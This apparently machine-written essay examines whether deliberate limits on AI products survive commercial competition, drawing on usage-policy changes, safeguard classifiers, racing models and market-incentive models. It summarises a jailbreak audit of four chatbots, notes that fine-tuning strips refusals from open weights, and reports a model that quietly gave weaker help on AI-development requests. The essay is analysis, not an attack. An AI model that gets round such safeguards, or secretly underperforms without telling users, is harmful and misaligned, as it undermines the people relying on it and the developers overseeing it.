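# Whether Deliberate Limits on AI Products Survive Commercial Competition

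## What companies restrict in AI products, and how restrictions are removed

AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, limit what their products will do. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models for political campaigning or real-money gambling. Anthropic's most capable public model passes many virology questions to a weaker one. These are capability restrictions, limits that a developer deliberately places on a product even though the underlying model could do the task.

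In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, so anything Mythos 5 will do that Fable 5 won't reflects a restriction rather than a lack of ability.

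Restrictions annoy some customers, and a rival can often sell a similar product without them. Some observers expect competition to weaken these restrictions. Others think customers reward careful companies, and still others think most loosening just corrects over-refusal (declining harmless requests). Which view is right may depend on the restriction, because restrictions differ widely in who can remove them and how much work that takes.

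### From log-in to answer

Before a request reaches the model, the company may check whose account it comes from. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported in January that OpenAI had begun to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, using signals such as the account's age and the hours when it is used. In August OpenAI launched a separate ChatGPT for Teens, and Koh (2026), in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*, noted that OpenAI automatically moves users there if its system judges them to be under 18. OpenAI also checks developers. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, reported that since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a physical identity document before they can use its advanced models, and that each document can be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days.

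A company can drop an age check by changing its sign-up process, without retraining the model. Users can often get past the check too. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a study for the Media Ecosystem Observatory at McGill University, found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI all accepted a birth date or a ticked box at sign-up without verifying it. But companies can't drop age checks where the law requires them, as do the state laws of September 2026 described in *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* (McConvey, 2026).

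The next kind of restriction is the usage policy, the written list of what customers may not do. It is the easiest restriction to change, because a company only has to edit a document. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records fourteen revisions since February 2021, when OpenAI specified that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. The current policy has no such ban. In late 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications, and two weeks later it stopped making them register the applications at all. The policy also allows case-by-case exceptions for approved partners. Revisions can also tighten the rules. The latest, in force since 20 November 2026, clarified a ban on using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them, which protects OpenAI's business at least as clearly as it protects the public.

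Companies do much of their policy enforcement with safeguard classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs and block whatever they classify as dangerous. When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a biology question, the system sends the question to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, and tells the user. Anthropic sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

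A good classifier is expensive to build but need not be expensive to run. Steel and colleagues report that Anthropic had 405 people try to break an early version and paid $95,000 in bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage design in which a very light check watches every exchange and a second classifier, adapted from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, does the heavier screening. This design needed 3.5% of the computing overhead of the previous generation and refused 0.05% of real traffic. With overhead that low, the saving would give a company little reason to switch the classifier off.

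Changing what a classifier blocks takes weeks. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks to stop a bypass that researchers at Amazon had found. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic did not need to change Fable 5 itself, either for this update or when it later loosened the biology classifier.

Refusals, in which a model declines a request, are trained into the main model through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that people rate well. Developers then add adversarial training, in which they attack the model with jailbreaks (prompts designed to make it do what it has learned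 to refuse) and train it to resist them. The effect can be large. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A company has to retrain a model to remove a trained refusal, and retraining is imprecise. Steel and colleagues ran the same attacks on two successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash. The overall success rate rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%. But attacks seeking self-harm content fell from 10 successes in 12 attempts to 4 in 12, while those seeking help with bullying a child rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6. There were few attempts in each category, but changes this large make it hard to assume that every weakened refusal was deliberate.

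Companies can also restrict a product without refusals, by leaving out a function or weakening it. Fable 5 launched with a limit on help with developing frontier AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would still answer these requests, but less well and without the user knowing. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Two days after the launch, following an outcry, Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) relayed the company's apology and its promise to make the limit visible, though Anthropic kept the limit. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the later Fable 5.2, lists a narrow set of AI-development tasks among those that go to a weaker model.

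### Four chatbots under the same attack

Because most of these layers sit outside the model, the same model can behave differently in different products. To try to measure this difference, Steel and colleagues had a language model try to get harmful content, such as self-harm methods or plans for violence, from four chatbots in May and June 2026. Each conversation started on a harmless topic and escalated over as many as 20 turns, and a second model scored the replies. Where they could, they tested each company's model through both the consumer app, which has all its protections, and the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, which usually has fewer.

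| Product | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded in the app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 3% in French, 10% in English |
| Meta AI | no public API | 5% |

ChatGPT's figures don't isolate what an app's protections add. The app mostly served a smaller model than the one behind the API, and Steel and colleagues could not separate the effect of the model from that of the protections. Only Claude ran the same model in both the app and the API, and its app was no safer, because nearly all the protection came from the model's own refusals. Meta AI got a similar result with a classifier that cut off 87% of the conversations, often at the harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for a day. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that companies choose very different levels of protection than that an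 app's outer layers reliably add much. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 remain the clearer case of one model with two sets of limits.

### Who gets the model

A company can also restrict who may use a model. In a restricted release, it gives the model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but at first let only a small group of testers use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work. A company can lift such limits by admitting more people, without any technical work on the model.

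The firmest restriction is a capability ceiling, a limit on how capable a model the company will train, release or give general access to. Ceilings can be temporary, as when OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A downloaded copy runs on the user's own machine, where the developer's account checks and classifiers don't apply. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove them by fine-tuning. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

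### Three ways a restriction comes off

The company may loosen the restrictions itself. Anthropic did this in early August 2026, when it replaced Fable 5's biology classifier. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, and that in testing the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

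Users can remove the restriction without the company's consent by jailbreaking a model the company hosts or fine-tuning one they have downloaded. The company can later block a jailbreak, but it cannot undo fine-tuning on a user's own copy.

The company may also rewrite a published commitment. Most large developers have a frontier safety framework, a policy on which safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Anthropic had revised its framework in early 2026 to narrow the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Under the new text, Anthropic commits to delay only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Users may never notice a rewrite like this, because it changes what the company has committed to do with later models and need not change any current product.

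### Was it the market?

Knowing that a company lifted a restriction does not reveal why. Four tests help to decide whether market pressure was responsible.

The company's stated reason for a change is the obvious first thing to check, but it is often not enough to explain the change. OpenAI says that it updates its usage policies to keep them from being "overly restrictive" or to protect users better, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) gives the same two reasons, which together would cover almost any change. A reason that mentions rivals deserves more weight, because a company has little to gain by volunteering it. Anthropic's revised framework comes close to giving such a reason when it refers to a lead.

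The second test is whether the change followed a rival's move. Axios reported that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and that the department stopped using Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. This shows that a competitor was ready to take the work, but not that OpenAI relaxed any rule in response. A contract of this kind was probably under discussion well before that day.

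Market pressure is also a more plausible cause of a removal when the restriction blocks something that many customers would pay for. Traffic is at best a rough guide to the revenue at stake. A limit that affects only 0.03% of requests may still affect significant revenue if those requests come from a few large laboratories.

The last test is whether something else explains the change as well. One possibility is better safeguards, since a company that can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones more accurately can safely block fewer. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Politics might also explain a change. Anthropic trained its stricter classifier in June after the US government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Or the company might be correcting an error. This last explanation is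 hard to separate from market pressure because, as Steel and colleagues argue, a product that refuses too much loses users to one that does not, so a company can have commercial reasons to fix a real mistake quickly.

The August change to Fable 5's biology classifier shows how the tests work together. Anthropic said it made the change because of false alarms, and did not mention a rival in its announcement. It did have a commercial motive, since it calls biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good and wants professional users there. But Anthropic had knowingly launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and the change mostly unblocked questions about things like lab results and symptoms. That looks like error correction, perhaps sped up by market pressure. Anthropic also kept its restriction on the commercially valuable uses. On its help page, it still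 advises against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development.

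## The case that competition wears restrictions down

The argument that competition wears restrictions down starts from the claim that a company looking only at its own income counts nearly all of the cost of a restriction but only part of the benefit. Anthropic's biology classifier, for example, gets in the way of professional users the company wants, while most of the people it protects will never pay Anthropic anything. Similarly, if a chatbot helps someone write a convincing scam, the victim is usually a stranger to the company that made the chatbot. If the chatbot refuses and the user moves to a rival, the company loses the subscription.

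Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and a market whose prices leave out such costs is a standard case of market failure. The law can correct this by making the company responsible pay. But Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

Managers who would give up some profit to protect people outside the company may still conclude that their restraint achieves nothing if users can get the same thing from a competitor. Each company then loosens its limits even though all of them would prefer that none did, which is a collective action problem. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list this failure to coordinate among the things that make every AI risk worse, and say that it can happen even when everyone agrees on the problem. People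 in the industry also make this argument, and Anthropic has used it to explain changes to its own safety framework.

### Two firms and one limit

Suppose two firms sell similar chatbots, and both block the same profitable use. The invented figures below are yearly profits.

| | Firm B restricts | Firm B lifts its limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A restricts | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 35, B earns 60 |
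| Firm A lifts its limit | A earns 60, B earns 35 | A earns 45, B earns 45 |

Firm A earns 10 more by lifting its limit, whatever B does. A's profit rises from 50 to 60 if B keeps its own limit, and from 35 to 45 if B lifts it. The same holds for B, so both firms lift their limits and earn 45 each, when they could have earned 50 by keeping them. Neither can fix this alone, because a firm that restores its limit while the other doesn't drops to 35. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

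Now suppose that lifting the limit also carries a one-in-five chance of a lawsuit that costs the firm 60, for an expected cost of 12. Against a rival that restricts, lifting now yields 48 and keeping the limit yields 50. Against a rival that lifts, the figures are 33 and 35. Both firms therefore keep the limit, as they would at any expected cost above 10.

But the cost has to fall on the firm that lifts the restriction. If a scandal makes customers distrust all chatbots and hurts both firms equally, the firm that caused it bears only half the damage, so the total must exceed 20 before restraint is worthwhile. The table also leaves out harm to strangers, because neither firm would act differently whether that harm was 5 or 500.

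The example also depends on both firms losing money when both lift their restrictions, but they could gain instead. OpenAI bans the use of its models for real-money gambling, and if every developer dropped such a ban, the new customers might leave all of them richer. If both firms in the example earned 55 after lifting, they would have no collective action problem. They would be happy to loosen together, and only outsiders would lose. The firms would then have no reason to sign an industry pact, which can help in the original example.

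### Models of an AI race

Most formal models of AI competition are about how fast companies will build more powerful systems and how much safety they will give up in the process. They therefore apply most directly to capability ceilings, and less directly to refusals.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early and influential paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

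Suppose two teams in an AI race know each other's capability and think losing is as bad as disaster. The weaker team loses nothing by risking disaster, so it cuts its safety to zero. If the stronger team is ahead by 0.3, it can keep a safety level of only about 0.3 without losing the race, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* makes the general point that cutting safety can be rational for each racer even when it leads to a high risk of a calamity in which nobody wins. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams, greater hostility between teams and, to their surprise, better information about rivals can raise the danger.

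*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

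Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for the firm that gets there. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), an earlier paper on risky technologies, similarly argues that players will be very reckless if recklessness brings a large enough advantage, even when they value winning far less than they fear being wiped out.

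A loss that a firm will suffer whatever it does gives it no reason to hold back. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan applies this idea to the United States and China, arguing that shared ruin doesn't affect either country's decision to race and that, as in the two-firm example, waiting becomes attractive again only if a country bears enough liability of its own.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab accepts the delay. A racing lab requires 33 times as much as the three labs would if they decided together. Part of the gap arises because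 each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, which triples the reduction it requires. Competition for the prize accounts for the rest.

In Gan's main scenario, the labs race through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals cut the share of their computing devoted to capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls only to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the rule would bring.

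These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the factor of 33 falls to about 7. I therefore put more weight on the direction of the result than on its size.

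The models also differ on whether restraint spreads. UChicago Harris reports that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down a little if the prize is large compared with what a lab keeps after losing, and speed up if it is comparatively small.

### When racers can respond to each other

In *Racing to the Precipice* each team chooses once, and in Gan's model each lab picks a single research share and keeps it. Real companies watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what current safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their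 profits, and the risk rises or stays the same as the more capable firm moves further past it. The model assumes that the firms ignore harm to everyone else.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is relative to what a firm gains by it. When the danger is low, a firm does better by racing, and no stable arrangement of the kind studied keeps both firms at the safe pace. When the danger is high, both firms can keep to the safe pace without government intervention, and racing at all times is no longer stable. When the danger is intermediate, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

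Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in this middle range. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by racing too, and 0.3396 by first slowing down and letting the rival catch up. That difference of only about 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing, even though both firms would earn more if both kept to the safe pace.

This result complicates the simple argument. A shared danger can give firms a reason to hold back if it is large enough to threaten their own profits. They have no such reason when a harm barely affects those profits, no matter how much it hurts other people.

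Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until release. Such a firm can race and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, if the danger never grows too large, restraint survives only when the delay is short enough.

Suppose the two firms in the example face the same choice every year, and each keeps its limit until it sees the other lift its limit, then lifts its own for good. The firm that lifts its limit first gains 10 in the first year and loses 5 in every later year. Keeping the limit pays if the firm values next year's profit at least two-thirds as much as this year's. If the rival takes two years to notice, that threshold rises to 82%.

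Information therefore has opposite effects in the two models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that learns its rival is close cuts safety, and no one can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can respond to a move they see, and the prospect of that response discourages the move. Their model looks more like the AI industry, where companies release models repeatedly and study each other's products.

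### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They analysed 338 online participants, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a participant chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company in front at the end won a 100-unit prize, but it could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often the company had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

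Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's main preregistered predictions held up. Those facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and participants' general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In the two-firm example, a higher private cost restores restraint, but these results suggest that real people may respond to such costs less sharply than the arithmetic implies.

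The rival's previous move predicted unsafe choices. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe. This fits the idea that when one company loosens its restrictions, others follow, but Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern in an exploratory analysis and warn against treating it as causal.

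The evidence that falling behind, the phrase in the paper's title, leads players to choose unsafe development is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses, and barely so. Among participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that those who were behind were slightly less likely to choose unsafe again.

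Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. A setback also hurt only the participant who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out the harm to others that is central to the argument.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports similar races between language models. The models differed in how they responded to risk, to opponents and to their own position, and presenting the same game in a different but equivalent way could change how they played, so they are probably poor stand-ins for company managers.

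### Tools that lose to agents

The independent writer Gwern Branwen made a different economic argument in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Some people had proposed to keep AI safe by building only tools, which answer questions and leave every action to a human. Branwen argued that such tools would lose to agents, which act on their own.

Buyers have two reasons to prefer an AI agent to a model that cannot act on its own. An agent saves them the time and wages of a person who approves each step. Acting also makes a system more intelligent, because the skills it uses to choose actions help it choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, and when to consult a database or run a program. A company that prevents its model from acting would therefore sell a less convenient and less capable product.

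The market has moved in the direction Branwen expected. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and newer agents handle much longer tasks. This shows that agents are valuable, but it doesn't show that rivals forced anyone to build them, because a company with no competitors would also want to sell the better product. Competition has more effect on how long a company can wait to build agents and how many human approvals it keeps.

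A developer can also restrict an agent, for example by making it ask before it spends money or by blocking a few dangerous tasks. Branwen's argument applies strongly to limits that slow down almost everything a customer does, such as requiring approval of every step. It is much weaker for a block on synthesising a pathogen, which most customers will never notice.

### From frontier races to everyday limits

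The racing models' results depend heavily on a large prize for being first. That assumption fits a company that expects advanced AI to speed up its own research and leave rivals behind, but it fits a chatbot's refusals poorly. Rivals can copy a looser rule quickly, and customers can use two chatbots at once, so a company that loosens first wins some sales but not the whole market. Gan's model leaves revenue from customer services out of the labs' payoffs, which makes it a poor guide to whether refusals drive customers away. In models where customers can recognise safety and will pay for it, competition can increase spending on safety.

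Most of the models also assume that speed and safety compete for the same resources, a trade-off that *Information Hazards in AI Races* calls inherent. This assumption is plausible for a lab deciding whether to delay a release for more testing. But an everyday filter can cost little to run, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do, and the company using one mainly risks losing sales.

The racing models assume that a catastrophe caused by one lab would also hit its rivals, but the harm from an ordinary chatbot usually falls on a user or a stranger. If the victim can trace the harm to the product, the company may face a lawsuit or a scandal that costs more than the restriction did, which gives it a selfish reason to keep the limit. If nobody can trace it, as with one scam message among millions, the company loses nothing. Everyday limits that prevent untraceable harm may be more fragile than the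 racing models suggest, because the company's own survival isn't at stake.

Hidden behaviour is a bigger problem in frontier development than in everyday products. Outsiders can test a released chatbot, as Steel and colleagues did with four of them, but they cannot easily see what a company is training or how much safety work it has skipped. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that third-party evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay before rivals find out. With everyday products, a rival can discover a loosened refusal by typing in a question. In the repeated game, this should help restraint, since the first company to loosen has only a brief advantage. But customers can see the difference too, and those who want the looser product can easily find it.

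The audit by Steel and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt that every refusal is a prisoner's dilemma. Their attacks succeeded far more often against ChatGPT and Gemini than against Claude. If weaker refusals were always the best strategy, a gap that wide should be hard to sustain among direct competitors. The most likely explanation is that few paying customers want the content the attacks were designed to elicit, such as self-harm methods or plans for violence, so a company gains little by supplying it. Competition puts more pressure on restrictions on cybersecurity work or autonomous action, because many legitimate customers would pay to have them lifted.

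## The case that markets reward restraint

In the two-firm example, each firm earned 10 more by lifting its limit. If keeping the limit also attracted staff and customers worth more than 10 to each firm, both would keep it, and competition would spread limits instead of removing them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top".

Time's *Inside Anthropic* reported a version of the argument in 2024, and Amodei restated it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. In the race Amodei describes, one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and market-like forces then push its rivals to adopt it. This differs from a rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

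Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some particular practice, and Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes apply similar pressure. When rivals copy the practice, Anthropic loses its hiring advantage, but any company that later dropped it would start losing candidates to the others.

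According to Amodei, the pressure on rivals to follow a standard is strongest when the leading company sets it, though standards set by other companies also have some effect. Presumably rivals find it easier to ignore the practices of a company that is losing. He admits that this creates a tension, because staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

This is an executive's account of his own company, so it is weak evidence of how often the mechanism works. Amodei also expects rivals to adopt published safety techniques, which can be partly checked against public documents. Anthropic published its first classifier design in early 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites OpenAI documents from the same year that describe a fast topic filter followed by a check that uses more compute, and Anthropic's 2026 design also has two stages. The similarity between the two companies' safeguards doesn't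 establish who learned from whom, or whether market pressure played a part.

Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead. Fortune (2026) quoted him in February as saying that Anthropic's safety work makes its commercial pressure "even harder". These sacrifices imply that the market does not fully compensate companies for restraint. More plausibly, it offsets part of their losses, by an amount that varies from one restriction to another.

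### Travel agencies and their chatbots

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how spending on safety can pay for itself. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot saves them money, but it may hurt an agency's reputation by giving someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

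The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over an access fee, and after that decides how much safety training to add. Finally, the agencies decide how much to sell, and prices settle where supply meets demand. Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with sales, because each earlier decision depends on what the players expect to happen later.

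Tsoy takes the effect of safety training from scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's errors fall as its training data grow. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* / *N*^β

Here *N* is the effective amount of safety data behind the agency's chatbot, *a* is the cost with perfect training, *b* is the avoidable cost of accidents before any extra training, and β sets how quickly that avoidable cost falls. If β is 0.5, an agency needs four times as much data to halve the avoidable cost. Each improvement is more expensive than the last, so the agency stops when another training example would cost more than it saves. The provider's data count for less than the agency's own because they fit the agency's business less closely.

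An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of its new customers come from other agencies. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than it would if the agencies were maximising their joint profit. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the two-firm example, except that it pushes towards safety.

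If β is 0.5 and the agencies' services are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, Tsoy's formulas imply that two competing agencies each have 21% more safety data than would maximise their joint profit. With five agencies, the excess is 76%.

More competition can also make chatbots less safe. Extra rivals shrink each agency's sales, so a given reduction in accidents saves it less money. In the same example, each agency ends up with about 22% less safety data when there are five agencies than when there are two, as long as the agencies still do some of the training themselves. With enough agencies, the provider may find it worthwhile to do all the training, because it can collect fees from every agency that benefits. Adding agencies then raises safety again.

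The provider may spend too little on training because it pays the full cost but gets back only what it can win in bargaining over fees. Suppose some extra training costs $7 million and would save each of ten agencies $1 million, and the provider can capture half of those savings through a flat fee. The provider would gain only $5 million, so it won't do the training, although the industry as a whole would come out $3 million ahead. The agencies would be willing to pay for the training together, but each bargains alone. Tsoy finds that the provider invests even less if it charges by usage.

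OpenAI and Anthropic are providers in this model, and the encouraging result is about the businesses that buy from them. Tsoy also sketches a version with several providers, in which firms face some cost of switching. Competition between the providers lowers their fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. The model therefore gives no reason to expect competition among AI developers to make them more careful.

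### Limits that customers would rather not have

Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the chatbot less useful. In effect, the agencies have already chosen the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness, and training helps the chatbot match it more closely. This assumption is reasonable for bad legal advice, which no agency wants to give, but not for restrictions on things customers want to buy, such as OpenAI's ban on real-money gambling. In those cases, the most profitable balance may be to have no restriction at all.

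The model also leaves out people who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as the victims of scams. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. An extension counts the harm to consumers when judging how good the outcome is, but the firms still ignore any accident that neither damages their reputation nor leads to a penalty.

Fines can make firms take some of this harm into account. In the model, higher penalties for accidents raise safety spending as long as training can prevent most accidents, but they also reduce profits. If a regulator only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, safety stays the same because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees.

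### Why a business might pay for refusals

Businesses that buy chatbots may be paying partly for refusals that annoy users. When a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the bank pays for it, but customers run into the refusals. The bank may have to compensate people for bad advice, and if the chatbot produces hate speech, screenshots will show the bank's name. A hospital has to keep patient records confidential. Any company has reason to worry that an outsider will talk the model into revealing company secrets.

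Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, found some evidence of this demand. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Amodei argued that selling to businesses also gives a company better incentives than selling to consumers. He said consumer companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which rewards them for making products addictive.

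But Kahn also reported that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better, especially in coding. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, adopted Claude for spreadsheets and presentations after finding that it handled them better. A customer who chooses Claude for coding also gets Anthropic's restrictions, so the purchase is poor evidence that the customer wanted those restrictions.

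Slower sales growth is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considered this disappointing after the company's earlier growth, and pointed to problems with data retention in Fable as well as unpopular Claude models and an impressive competitor in OpenAI's Astra. The data retention problems may well have reduced sales, but product quality is at least as good an explanation.

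### The running cost of a classifier

Customers don't have to value a restriction very highly if it costs almost nothing to run, but early classifiers were expensive. Anthropic said in February 2025 that its first prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. An updated version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In the original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, that version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude's app, or about 19 more refusals.

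Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing cost of the 2026 system at roughly 1%. For a company that spends $100 million running a model, the classifiers would cost about $1 million, down from $23.7 million. A rival without classifiers could previously have undercut a careful company noticeably, but now gains hardly any advantage by skipping them.

Most of the saving comes from the light first check, which reuses calculations the main model makes while writing its answer and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the heavier classifier.

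Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures come from different tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared the new system with a rebuilt version of the old one, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. On that comparison, refusals fell by just under a third. The new figure may also include some requests that were dangerous, since it covers everything the classifier flagged.

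A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but the mistakes probably fall mostly on people in related sciences, because these classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A restriction that is cheap to run can still drive away some valuable customers, as Fable 5's much stricter biology classifier could have done. Lower running costs do little to keep such a restriction in place.

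### Protection for people who aren't paying

The main objection to the race to the top is that customers reward safety mainly when they can see it and it protects them. A bank can test whether a chatbot leaks account details, but it can't easily tell whether the developer has done enough to stop the model from helping someone make a pathogen. Even if it could, the bank would get only a tiny share of the benefit from better safeguards, so it has little reason to pay extra for them.

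Anthropic's S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, has drawn a similar complaint. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Anthropic's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else. That imbalance is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities, because such filings are meant to inform investors.

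More tellingly, Mowshowitz observed that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic were confident that the market rewards such restraint, it would have good reason to advertise that willingness to investors. This is one critic's reading, though, and investors may not want what customers want.

The best reply to the objection is that the same safeguard often protects both the customer and the public. Kahn reported that many business customers thought Claude was harder to push past its guardrails, whether to get bioweapon instructions, company secrets or hate speech. If a developer trains its model to resist manipulation because banks pay for that, the model also becomes harder for criminals to misuse, which gives some protection to people who aren't customers.

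The strength of this reply depends on how much the safeguards overlap. A classifier that looks only for weapons-related content does almost nothing for a bank, whose data would be just as secure without it. Developers probably keep such a classifier less because customers demand it than because it costs little to run and they fear being blamed for a disaster.

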